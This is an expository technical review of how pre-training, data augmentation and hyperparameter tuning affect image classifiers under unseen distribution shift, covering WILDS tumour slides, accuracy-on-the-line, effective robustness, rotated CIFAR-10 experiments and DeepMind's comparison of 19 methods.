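# Pre-training, data augmentation and hyperparameter tuning under unseen distribution shift

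## Distribution shift, the three tools and how robustness is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and that of the data it is used on. It arises when people collect training data in one place or period and apply the model in another, and it usually lowers accuracy, sometimes greatly. Most developers already take three steps that might reduce this loss: they start from a model trained on a large general dataset (pre-training), add altered copies of the training examples (data augmentation), and search for good values of settings such as the learning rate (hyperparameter tuning). Experiments are needed to determine how much each step helps when nobody could sample the new data beforehand.

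*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, includes a standard example from medical imaging. Koh and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour tissue. The slides came from five hospitals, and the one used for the final test contributed no training data. The classifiers were right on 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals but only 70.3% of patches from the test hospital, where guessing would give 50%. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and staining is probably the main cause of the drop. Some of the drop may also occur because the test hospital's slides are harder to classify. Where they can, Koh and colleagues prefer to compare models on the same target data, but that requires labelled training examples from the target.

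Newer models have the same problem. Pathology software now often builds on foundation models, large networks pre-trained on big collections of slides, and Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 of them. They used the nearest neighbours of each patch in a model's internal representation to predict which medical centre the patch came from. Balanced accuracy was 0.91 to 1.00, about as high as for separating tumour from normal tissue. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) reports how this can affect comparisons between slides. In its test, a model must pick which of two images is closer to a reference image, where one shows the right tissue class but comes from another institution and the other shows the wrong class but comes from the same institution.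 On one large collection the pathology models scored 18–44%, against 63–69% when all the images came from one institution. A score below half means that the model chose the image from the same institution more often than the image of the right tissue class.

Each hospital here is a domain: a group of data collected under one set of conditions. The domains available for training are the source domains, and the unseen one that decides the model's score is the target. Data from the same distribution as the training set are in-distribution (ID); data from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). The baseline in nearly every experiment is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training. It looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples,

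$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a measure of error. Every patch counts the same whichever hospital it came from. Nothing in the formula rewards a model for ignoring the stain.

A target domain is "unseen" if the developer has no data from it, not even unlabelled inputs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, distinguish this setting from domain adaptation, where the developer has target inputs but no target labels. In domain adaptation, a few hundred unlabelled slides from the new hospital would be enough to measure its colours and correct for them. The restriction to unseen targets also rules out training several versions of a model and keeping whichever does best at the new hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the choice of hyperparameters "a learning problem at least as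 hard as fitting the model", and a developer who uses target data to make that choice has solved part of the problem with data that would not be available in a real deployment. Pre-training blurs the definition somewhat. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual formal statement does not mention pre-trained weights, and that weights from a web-sized dataset may already carry information about the supposedly unseen domain.

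### Shifts inside and outside the support

Two distribution shifts can reduce accuracy by the same amount for quite different reasons. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs. Suppose that 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The setting then has a spurious correlation with the label, meaning a link that holds in the training data but may not hold in the target. A model that looked only at the setting would be right 90% of the time in training. If the frequencies were reversed in the target, the same model would be right 10% of the time, even though the training data included every kind of picture found in the target, such as dogs indoors. This is an in-support shift, in which every target input could reasonably have come from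 the training distribution but the frequencies differ.

Now suppose all the training photographs were taken in daylight and all the target ones at night. Reweighting the training set cannot produce a night photograph, so the shift is out-of-support and the model has to extrapolate.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, put numbers on a closely related distinction. They consider features $z$ that do not determine the label, with density $p$ in training and $q$ in the target. Features that occur in only one of the two environments form a set $\mathcal{S}$; those that occur in both form a set $\mathcal{T}$. Diversity shift and correlation shift are then

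$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{S}}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{T}}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz,$$

and both lie between 0 and 1. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the reversal of indoor and outdoor frequencies has a correlation shift of 0.8 and no diversity shift. The move from day to night has a diversity shift of 1. (The match with in-support and out-of-support is not exact. Ye and colleagues assume that class frequencies stay fixed, whereas a change in those alone is also an in-support shift.)

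They estimate that diversity shift dominates in the tumour slides, which fits the unfamiliar colours of slides from a new hospital. But a single move between hospitals can involve both kinds of shift. Grisi and colleagues describe a case in which one source hospital sends mostly malignant slides and another mostly benign ones. A model trained on such slides can learn the stain as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and it will then fail even on colours that were common in training.

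### What each tool changes

Pre-training changes the starting weights. A neural network learns through small adjustments to its weights that lower the loss on the training data. Without pre-training, the weights start as random numbers, and with it, they start at values learned from a much larger dataset, such as the photograph collection ImageNet. The developer can then fine-tune, which updates all the weights on the task data, or use linear probing, which freezes the network and trains only a last layer on top. Neither adds tumour slides to the task data, but the starting point can still matter. Slides from a handful of hospitals don't determine how the network should respond to colours those hospitals never produced, so the initial weights still influence how it responds to them.

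Augmentation changes the training inputs but keeps their labels, so it assumes that the changes should not affect the label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a typical recipe of crops of random size and shape, horizontal flips, random colour changes, and a 10% chance of turning the image grey. They expect augmentation to help most where the alterations resemble the differences between domains. Random colour changes, for example, might imitate the stain used by a hospital absent from the training data, and so turn part of an out-of-support shift into an in-support one. However, the developer has to guess what will vary. Researchers who built the shift already know, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out augmentation by rotation for a test on rotated digits.

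Hyperparameter tuning changes how the model is trained on the data, through settings such as the learning rate, the penalty on large weights (weight decay) and the length of training. For a WILDS dataset of cell images, Koh and colleagues searched a grid of 12 combinations, made up of three learning rates, two penalties and two warm-up lengths. For an unseen shift, it matters how the best combination is chosen. The usual method is ID validation, which holds back part of the source data and keeps the combination with the highest accuracy on it. This method gives no advantage to a setting that helps only at the new hospital. The WILDS experiments instead used validation data from domains outside both the training and the test set.

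### Accuracy on the line

OOD accuracy alone is not enough to compare how robust the tools make a model, because a better model tends to be more accurate both in and out of distribution. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted the accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet classifiers on the original test set against their accuracy on ImageNetV2, a replica that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by nearly the same procedure. All 78 were less accurate on the replica, and a single curve predicted their ImageNetV2 accuracy from their original accuracy almost perfectly.

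Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line* and tested it much more widely, on more than 3,000 models, from random forests to large neural networks. On satellite photographs from later years, the straight-line fit had an $R^2$ of 0.984 (1 would be perfect). For the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10 and a replica of it, they also varied one thing at a time. Changing the hyperparameters, stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the training set moved models along the same line.

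The line is straight only on a suitable scale. Miller and colleagues transform both accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84.1% becomes 1. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The step from 98% to 99% becomes about ten times as long as the step from 50% to 51%, which seems fair because the former halves the error rate.

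Why should there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues offer a toy model, and it is worth a few lines of algebra. Two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, have inputs scattered normally around $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in $d$ dimensions, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each. In the target, $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\sigma$ becomes $\gamma\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has ID accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta^{\top}\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. Writing out its OOD accuracy in the same way gives

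$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a straight line, the same for every classifier. The second depends on the angle between the classifier's weights $\theta$ and the direction of the shift $\Delta$. If the two directions are unrelated, this term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$, because unrelated directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. When $\theta$ depends only on source data, it can point towards $\Delta$ only by luck, whatever learning rate produced it. Miller and colleagues note that pre-training data may contain information about $\Delta$ and so lift a model off the line. By the same reasoning, augmentation could too, if its designer guessed the direction. Real images are not two Gaussian clouds, and this argument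 is an intuition rather than an explanation of the satellite result.

Later work has partly confirmed the trend. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually stronger alterations, larger models did better out of distribution, but higher ID accuracy accounted for the gain. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) assumes the link holds in language models and subtracts its effect before comparing anything else. But in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), ImageNet accuracy correlates at 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNetV2 and at only about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches and other renditions. The trend also has outright exceptions, including the tumour slides. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies subsets of popular test sets where higher ID accuracy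 predicts lower OOD accuracy.

Where the line does hold, it supplies the baseline that a measure of robustness needs. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy predicts. In the probit version that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, one fits a slope $\hat a$ and an intercept $\hat b$ to models trained from scratch, and then computes for any model $M$

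$$\mathrm{ER}(M)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(M)-\Phi\big(\hat a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(M))+\hat b\big).$$

An invented example shows how this differs from simply looking at the drop. Let the fitted slope be 0.8 and the intercept −0.3.

| Invented model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy predicted by the line | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: first attempt, from scratch | 84.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 0 |
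| B: A with better hyperparameters | 93.3% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 0 |
| C: A with pre-trained starting weights | 84.1% | 69.1% | 78.8% | 9.7 points |

Model B has moved along the line. Its OOD accuracy is 12.5 points higher than A's and its drop between the two tests is smaller, but its effective robustness is zero because any from-scratch model with 93.3% ID accuracy is expected to do as well. Model C is above the line, so its effective robustness is positive. A hospital choosing a model should still pick B, because it makes fewer mistakes on the new slides.

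A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate under shift than comparable models. Taori and colleagues tested models trained on images altered to fool them. On one set of video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy under shift was on average 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without this training. Measuring effective robustness also requires knowing which data count as ID. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) warns that a single ID test set can be misleading when the models were trained on different data, and that a test set may no longer be OOD for a model pre-trained on much of the web.

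With those cautions, we can ask whether each tool in each experiment moves a model along the line or above it. Judging by the toy model, tuning by ID validation should only move models along the line, because it has no access to the direction of the shift. The evidence for pre-training is mixed, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues found large gains in effective robustness on some shifts and almost none on others. The effect of augmentation should depend on how well the alterations happen to match the shift.

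## Rotated photographs of birds and cats: the three tools on one small task

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Are All Unseen Data Out-of-Distribution?*, tried pre-training and augmentation on the small task of telling birds from cats in photographs rotated by an angle that never occurs in the training data. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, had already tried both tools and hyperparameter tuning on a related task with the same birds and cats. The rotation task is artificial, but the shift is described by a single number, the angle, so it is easy to see whether the training data cover it. Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation of why pre-training and augmentation should help, but it holds up less well than their experiment.

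The photographs come from CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues made two source domains from the birds and cats, one with upright images and one with images rotated by 60°. They pooled equal numbers of images from both to train a small ten-layer network, then tested it on 400 images at one unseen angle. They varied that angle from 30° to 150° and repeated everything ten times with different random samples.

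Before using any of the tools, they measured how the error at the unseen angle changed as the training set grew. At small rotations such as 30°, more training images steadily lowered the error, as they would on in-distribution data. At large rotations the error stayed high and did not fall steadily, and in places it rose. The results for blur were similar. A network trained on sharp and slightly blurred images got better at light blur with more data, but did not reliably improve at extreme blur.

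The rise is not universal, though. For handwritten digits, with 0° and 30° as the source angles, the error fell with more data at every unseen angle up to 60°, and merely levelled off at a higher value when the angle was larger. Between CIFAR-10 and a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, more data helped throughout. (Zhang and colleagues file the rotations under correlation shift. By the definitions of Ye and colleagues they are a diversity shift, since no training image has the target's angle.)

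Why would more data stop helping? Zhang and colleagues have a one-dimensional model in which one can work this out. The classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant, puts a threshold halfway between the averages of the two classes. In the first source domain the classes centre on $-\mu$ and $\mu$, with a standard deviation of 1. The second source domain has the same pattern moved to the right by $\Delta_0$, and the target has it moved by $\Delta_1$. With $N$ training examples, half from each source, the threshold lands on average at $\Delta_0/2$, with variance $1/N$. The expected error in the target is then

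$$R_t=\tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\mu-g}{\sqrt{1+1/N}}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\mu+g}{\sqrt{1+1/N}}\right)\right],\qquad g=\Delta_1-\tfrac12\Delta_0.$$

The size of the training set matters only through $1/N$, which measures how much the threshold varies from sample to sample. The gap $g$ is the distance between the threshold's average position and its best position for the target, and more source data doesn't shrink it. Zhang and colleagues set $\Delta_0=1.2$, so the threshold settles at 0.6. Suppose, for illustration, that $\mu=1$. If the target has moved by 0.6, the error falls from 17.0% with ten examples to 15.9% with unlimited data. If it has moved by 1.6, the error falls only from 26.4% to 26.1%, so the extra data barely helps.

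With these values, the error in the model levels off but does not rise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks' error rises because of overfitting, with more data leading the networks to learn patterns specific to images at 0° and 60°. That seems plausible, but they did not test it separately.

### What augmentation and pre-training did

Zhang and colleagues used random crops, flips and padding for augmentation. This raised the error at the unseen angle when there were few training images, but lowered the error at both 30° and 135° when there were more.

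Pre-training began to help with fewer images. The network was first trained with 100 passes through shrunken ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned on the rotated birds and cats. The error dropped sharply even with few fine-tuning images. As the training set grew, the advantage narrowed and the error rose again, most clearly at 135°, but it stayed below that of the network without pre-training.

It is hard to say how much of this is robustness, because the curves show the error only at the unseen angle. The ImageNet photographs come from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, including birds and cats. A network pre-trained on them has already learned features of birds and cats, so it would presumably do better at 0° and 60° too. Without the error at those angles, we can't tell whether pre-training or augmentation lifted the network above the line that links ID and OOD accuracy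 or only moved it along that line.

### The convex hull of the source domains

Zhang and colleagues start their explanation from the observation that an unseen domain need not be an unfamiliar one. The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex shape that contains them; for three points it is a triangle. Here the points are distributions, and the hull of the source domains $e_1,\dots,e_k$ is the set of all their mixtures,

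$$\mathrm{Con}=\Big\{\sum_{i}\alpha_i e_i\;:\;\alpha_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1\Big\}.$$

A clinic might have 30% of its tissue samples stained and scanned at hospital A and 70% at hospital B. If its patients resemble the hospitals' own, its slides lie in the hull of the two hospitals' data, even though the clinic supplied no training data.

To measure how far apart two domains are, Zhang and colleagues use the $\mathcal H$-divergence. For a class $\mathcal H$ of yes-or-no classifiers, it is

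$$d_{\mathcal H}(e',e'')=2\sup_{f\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr_{x\sim e'}[f(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\sim e''}[f(x)=1]\big|.$$

In practice, estimating the divergence means training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, as Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) do in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*. The divergence is 0 if no classifier in the class beats guessing and 2 if one is always right. Zhang and colleagues take from the same paper their central lemma, that if no two source domains are more than $\epsilon$ apart, then no two mixtures of them are either. This holds because the difference between two mixtures is a weighted average of differences between pairs of source domains, and an average cannot exceed its largest member.

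Now let $\delta$ be the largest divergence between any two domains, the target included. Zhang and colleagues call a target OOD if it is further than $\epsilon$ from every mixture of the sources, and in-distribution if it is within $\epsilon$ of every mixture. For a classifier $f$ with error $R_s^i(f)$ on source domain $i$ and $R_t(f)$ on an OOD target, they give the bound

$$R_t(f)\le\sum_i R_s^i(f)+\delta+\epsilon+\lambda.$$

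The sum is the part that training can reduce. It adds the source errors instead of averaging them, which makes the bound loose. The $\epsilon$ covers the distance from a source domain to the mixture nearest the target, and $\delta$ covers the distance from that mixture to the target. An in-distribution target is within $\epsilon$ of every source, so the same argument would need only $\epsilon$ in place of $\delta+\epsilon$. The $\lambda$ measures how much the correct labels in the target disagree with those in the sources. It is zero for rotated photographs, since rotating a photograph of a bird doesn't change its correct label.

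On this account, pre-training and augmentation help because more varied data widen the hull, making the target more likely to fall inside it and so count as in-distribution. Hyperparameter tuning adds no data, so by the same reasoning it should leave the hull unchanged. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) similarly calls for diverse data or strong augmentation to bring the unseen distribution within the mixtures. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) extends the lemma from inputs alone to inputs and labels together, so it also covers changes in class frequencies.

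### Why the hull does not explain the experiment

A mixture of upright images and images at 60° contains no images at 30°, whatever the proportions. The easy and hard test angles therefore both lie outside the hull, so hull membership cannot explain the difference between them.

A rotation of 30° lies between the training angles, but the angle is a parameter of how the images are generated, not a distribution over them. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) defines interpolation as reweighting the training distributions. A footnote adds that, with a model of how the data arise, it would be natural to interpolate that model's parameters instead.

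If the target is inside the hull, so that its inputs and labels together follow a mixture of the source domains with weights $\alpha_i$, the error of any fixed classifier is $\sum_i\alpha_iR_s^i(f)$. It therefore cannot exceed the error on the worst source domain, and this bound doesn't need $\epsilon$. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this fact to show that guarding against every mixture is the same problem as guarding against each source domain separately.

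Albuquerque and colleagues' tighter bound adds $\gamma+\epsilon$, where $\gamma$ is the distance from the target to the nearest mixture. Inside the hull, $\gamma$ is zero, so the bound adds only $\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues replace $\gamma$ with the largest distance between any two domains. That seems a pity, because $\gamma$ is the only quantity in the bound that could have distinguished 30° from 135°.

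A higher upper bound on the error also does not imply a higher error, as the one-dimensional model shows. With $\mu=1$ and unlimited data, the classifier errs on 20.0% of examples from each source domain, both of which are in the hull. A target shifted by 0.6 is outside the hull because it is not a mixture of the two sources, but its error is only 15.9% because the classifier's threshold happens to be optimal for that target.

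Showing that a classifier must be less accurate on data outside the hull would require a lower bound on its error. An earlier version of the paper, *Data Mixture in Training Un-assures Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), gave the source errors plus $2\epsilon+\lambda$ as a lower bound on the OOD error. This bound cannot hold in general, because a classifier that made no mistakes in any domain would violate it whenever the source domains differed. The final version keeps only the upper bound.

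Zhang and colleagues also use two criteria for OOD data that can give different results. They describe OOD data as data outside the hull, but their formal definition uses distance from the mixtures, with $\epsilon$ as the cut-off. In the one-dimensional model, the target moved by 0.6 is outside the hull, but the formal definition makes it in-distribution because it is closer to each source than the sources are to each other.

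A network that can learn to separate birds from cats can probably also learn to separate upright photographs from tilted ones, much as Grisi and colleagues could identify the hospital from a slide. In that case $\epsilon$ is close to 2, the largest value the divergence can take, and almost no target could count as OOD under the definition, not even images at 135°. The bound on the error rate would also be uninformative, because it would be above 2 and an error rate never exceeds 1.

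The claim that the tools widen the hull is true of augmentation, since altered images add new distributions to the mix, but the target may still lie outside the hull. Crops do not rotate anything. A left–right flip turns a photograph tilted by 60° into one tilted by 60° the other way, which is no closer to 135°. An upside-down flip would turn it into one at 120°, which is much closer, but Zhang and colleagues do not specify which kind of flip they used. Neither kind produces an image at 135°. The gain from augmentation may well come from better recognition of birds and cats in general.

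The claim is even less precise for pre-training. The ImageNet photographs are not part of the fine-tuning data and were not rotated by 135°. One could define the hull over the network's internal representations instead of its inputs, but pre-training changes how the network represents both the target and the sources, so the target might not move inside the hull.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a selector to pick varied subsets of the training images and compared it with random weighting. With large training sets, both methods lowered the error at 135°. They attribute this to a wider hull, but a selection from images at 0° and 60° contains no new angle, so something other than coverage of the target must have changed.

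### Unfamiliar images inside the training set

Zhang and colleagues borrowed much of their set-up from De Silva and colleagues, who studied a different problem. In that problem, the developer has some data from the target, but it is mixed with other data and the developer does not know which examples are which. In one experiment, the target task is again to tell birds from cats, with 100 training images. De Silva and colleagues added growing numbers of ships and trucks under the same two labels, trained the same kind of small network on all the images, and tested it on birds and cats.

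Adding a few foreign images lowered the error but adding many raised it, including when the foreign images were birds and cats rotated by a large angle. At 60° and 135°, training on twenty rotated images for every upright one gave a higher error than training on fewer rotated images.

Fisher's discriminant again makes the reason visible. Let there be $n$ target examples and $m$ foreign ones, moved by $\Delta$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The threshold should be at 0, and its expected squared error is

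$$\left(\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\right)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}.$$

The first term is the bias, which arises because foreign examples shift the threshold towards themselves. The second is the variance, which shrinks with every example, foreign or not. De Silva and colleagues use $n=100$, $\Delta=1.6$ and $\sigma=10$, which gives a squared error of 1.00 with no foreign examples, 0.90 with 28 and 1.14 with 100. The first 28 reduce the variance by more than they add in bias, but by 100 the added bias is larger than the reduction. With more target data there is less variance to remove, and in their experiments the initial benefit shrank or vanished.

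They tried all three tools on the mixture of birds, cats, ships and trucks. Augmentation with crops and flips lowered the error overall, and so did pre-training. They pre-trained on 14,000 ImageNet photographs of birds and cats, the target classes, then used linear probing followed by fine-tuning. With either tool, the error still rose as the share of ships and trucks grew.

They tuned the hyperparameters separately for each number of foreign images, using a validation set that contained only birds and cats. This gave the developer an unrealistic advantage, because a real developer would have to take the validation data from the same contaminated collection. The error still rose, and a real developer could hardly expect to do better.

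De Silva and colleagues also compared a theoretical bound with the true error, which Zhang and colleagues did not do with theirs. The bound, which they computed for the one-dimensional model, was from the same family and also based on a divergence between domains. It was far too loose to be informative, and in several cases it did not fall and then rise as the true error did.

Tuning the weights in the training loss did remove the harm from extra foreign images. De Silva and colleagues gave weight $\alpha$ to the average loss on target images and $1-\alpha$ to the average loss on foreign ones, then searched for the best $\alpha$ on target data. The best $\alpha$ was close to 1 but never exactly 1, so even the ships and trucks helped slightly. With augmentation added, equal weights were enough to remove the harm.

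The benefit of tuning therefore depends on which settings the search covers, since a search over learning rates may find nothing where a search over $\alpha$ succeeds. But the weighting requires the developer to know which images are foreign, and choosing the best weight also requires held-out target images. For photographs at an unseen angle, the developer has no target images to weight or to validate on.

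## DeepMind's comparison of 19 methods on six datasets

A result about rotated birds and cats may not hold for other images or other shifts. For a far larger study, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), Wiles, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 85,000 image classifiers, using 19 methods on six datasets, with five random seeds for every setting. Pre-training and augmentation usually did at least as well as algorithms designed specifically for distribution shift, but neither helped on every dataset. Later experiments suggest that some of the failures came from the choice of network and settings rather than from the data.

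### Shifts as changes in attribute frequencies

Wiles and colleagues describe an image $x$ by attributes $y^1,\dots,y^K$, such as the shape and colour of an object. One attribute is the label, and the rest are nuisances that the classifier should ignore. They write the distribution of images and attributes as

$$p(y^{1:K},x)=p(y^{1:K})\,p(x\mid y^{1:K}),$$

where the first factor gives the frequency of each combination of attributes and the second gives the images that a combination can produce. They assume that a distribution shift changes only the first factor. A blue heart looks the same in training and in use, but it may be rare in one and common in the other.

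Their running example is dSprites, simple drawings of hearts, ellipses and squares, which they coloured red, green or blue. The classifier must identify the shape. In the test set all nine combinations of shape and colour are equally common, and the training set departs from this in one of three ways. With a spurious correlation, each shape has its own colour (all hearts might be red, for example), except in a small number $N$ of images where shape and colour are unrelated. A classifier that used only colour would be right on almost every training image but on only a third of the test images. With low-data drift, red and green shapes are plentiful but only $N$ training images are blue. With unseen data shift, no training image is blue. Wiles and colleagues still require at least two colours in training, which gives the network a chance to learn that colour is irrelevant.

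In principle, reweighting could undo a spurious correlation or low-data drift. Weighting each training image by $p(y^{1:K})/p_{\mathrm{train}}(y^{1:K})$ gives rare combinations the share they have under $p$. If blue shapes never occur in training, their denominator is zero and no weight helps. Unseen data shift is therefore out-of-support, whereas spurious correlation and low-data drift stay in-support as long as $N$ is at least 1.

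Wiles and colleagues built the same shifts from five other datasets. Three show simple objects: shapes in a computer-drawn room (Shapes3D), objects on a robot arm (MPI3D) and toys (SmallNORB). The other two come from WILDS and are Camelyon17 (the tumour slides from five hospitals) and iWildCam (animal photographs from automatic cameras). Some of the shifts are severe. On Shapes3D, only two of the ten object colours appear in training under unseen data shift. Under the spurious correlation on Camelyon17, each hospital supplies only tumour tissue or only healthy tissue, apart from the $N$ exceptions.

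The difficulty also depends on which attribute is the label. On dSprites, every method was almost perfect when Wiles and colleagues had it predict the colour of shapes absent from training, instead of the shape of objects in an unseen colour. Presumably colour is so easy to detect that a new shape does not reduce accuracy.

### The ranking under each shift

The 19 methods are five network architectures, five kinds of augmentation, five domain-generalisation algorithms, two adaptive methods that adjust the training to difficult examples or to each domain, and two methods that first learn a general representation. One of the last two is pre-training on ImageNet and then fine-tuning the whole network.

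Four of the five augmentations are heuristic, meaning they apply alterations from a ready-made list. Standard ImageNet augmentation uses random crops and colour changes, while AugMix, RandAugment and AutoAugment combine alterations from longer lists. The fifth, which Wiles and colleagues call CycleGAN, is learned. They first train a generator network to convert an image from one attribute value to another, for example a red heart into a blue one. The generator must be able to restore the original from the converted image, a classifier must recognise the new colour, and a third network must be unable to tell converted images from real ones. They then convert each training image to a random colour, keep its shape label, and train the final classifier on the converted images alone.

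| Shift | Best on average | Also helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN | Pre-training, standard ImageNet augmentation |
| Low-data drift | Pre-training | CycleGAN, ImageNet augmentation, most domain-generalisation algorithms |
| Unseen data shift | Pre-training and ImageNet augmentation | CycleGAN, other heuristic augmentation, DANN (a domain-generalisation algorithm) |

CycleGAN probably led under spurious correlation because giving hearts random colours breaks the link between shape and colour. However, it needs more information than pre-training or heuristic augmentation, because the developer has to know the colour or the hospital of every training image. The generator can also only shuffle the colours in the training set, which may be why it gained less than pre-training did under unseen data shift. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) describes a similar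 limit for newer image generators that help diagnostic models cope with a different patient population. These generators succeed when they bring in outside data with relevant information about the target, and a developer needs labelled target data to check that they have.

Specialised algorithms added little. The best was DANN, which trains a second network to predict the domain from the classifier's internal features, and trains the classifier to make that prediction fail. It helped most under low-data drift and unseen data shift, but was rarely much better than heuristic augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that no such algorithm clearly beat carefully tuned ERM. Wiles and colleagues found improvements over ERM, but most came from pre-training and augmentation.

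Under unseen data shift, pre-training did best on the four simpler datasets but not on Camelyon17 or iWildCam. On Camelyon17, augmentation or DANN did best. On iWildCam, the best results came from a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and from a small multilayer network, both trained from scratch. Pre-training did not help under the spurious correlation on Camelyon17.

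When Wiles and colleagues shrank the whole training set, heuristic augmentation did poorly, while pre-training and CycleGAN kept their advantage. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that crops and flips raised the error on birds and cats when there were few training images.

On the simpler datasets, some of the gain from using a pre-trained network may come from larger images. Wiles and colleagues resized all images to a width of 224 pixels for the pre-trained network, and the images in these datasets were originally 64 or 96 pixels wide. A larger input gives the same network more positions at which to detect a feature, which alone could raise accuracy.

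### Augmentation as imitation of missing data

Wiles and colleagues use their formula to explain why augmentation has mixed results. Recolouring a red heart blue gives an image that $p(x\mid\text{heart, blue})$ could have produced, which adds a combination the training set lacked. On this account, augmentation works to the extent that its images resemble the true images for some combination of attributes. If it produces other images, the network may use capacity on variation it will never encounter.

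Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, where object colour shifts. They lowered accuracy on Camelyon17, which is surprising because the hospitals' slides differ mainly in their stain. The random changes probably do not resemble the differences between real stains, and augmentation designed for the slides can do better. Inverting the colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but hurt on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam.

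The explanation is plausible, but these results do not really test it. Wiles and colleagues did not measure how closely an alteration imitates real images, so they had to judge that largely from whether it helped. One result fits the explanation badly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, trained the default WILDS network on Camelyon17 and got 70.8% with ordinary training, 82.0% with RandAugment and 91.8% with mixup. Mixup averages two images and their labels, and no hospital produces slides that look like two slides on top of each other. (With the other pre-trained networks they tried, mixup had no consistent advantage over RandAugment.)

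### How the choice of validation data affects the comparison

In most settings, Wiles and colleagues chose hyperparameters by in-distribution (ID) validation. When the training images have a spurious correlation between shape and colour, the validation images have it too, so a network that relies on colour does very well on them. Validation accuracy is then almost no help in selecting a network that relies on shape, and CycleGAN's lead in that setting is unlikely to come from tuning.

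For unseen data shift on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, Wiles and colleagues used the OOD validation sets from WILDS, so they could select settings that were robust to a new hospital or camera. They used ID validation on the four simpler datasets, where they could not select for robustness to a new colour or viewing angle. Repeating the selection on Camelyon17 and iWildCam with ID validation made little difference to the order of the methods. OOD validation gave slightly better top results on Camelyon17, and ID validation gave better ones on iWildCam.

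Wiles and colleagues tried only three learning rates (0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001) for most methods, so the comparison does not show how much tuning can achieve. They say that much larger searches might give better results for each method.

### Different images favour different pre-training

Liu and colleagues point out that Wiles and colleagues evaluated only one pre-trained network, a ResNet50 (a standard convolutional network with 50 layers), and studied pre-training and augmentation separately. Liu and colleagues combined the two, fine-tuning seven pre-trained networks with augmentation on five datasets, for a total of 1,330 models. Besides Camelyon17 and iWildCam, they used Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds), FMoW (satellite photographs) and DomainNet (objects in six visual styles).

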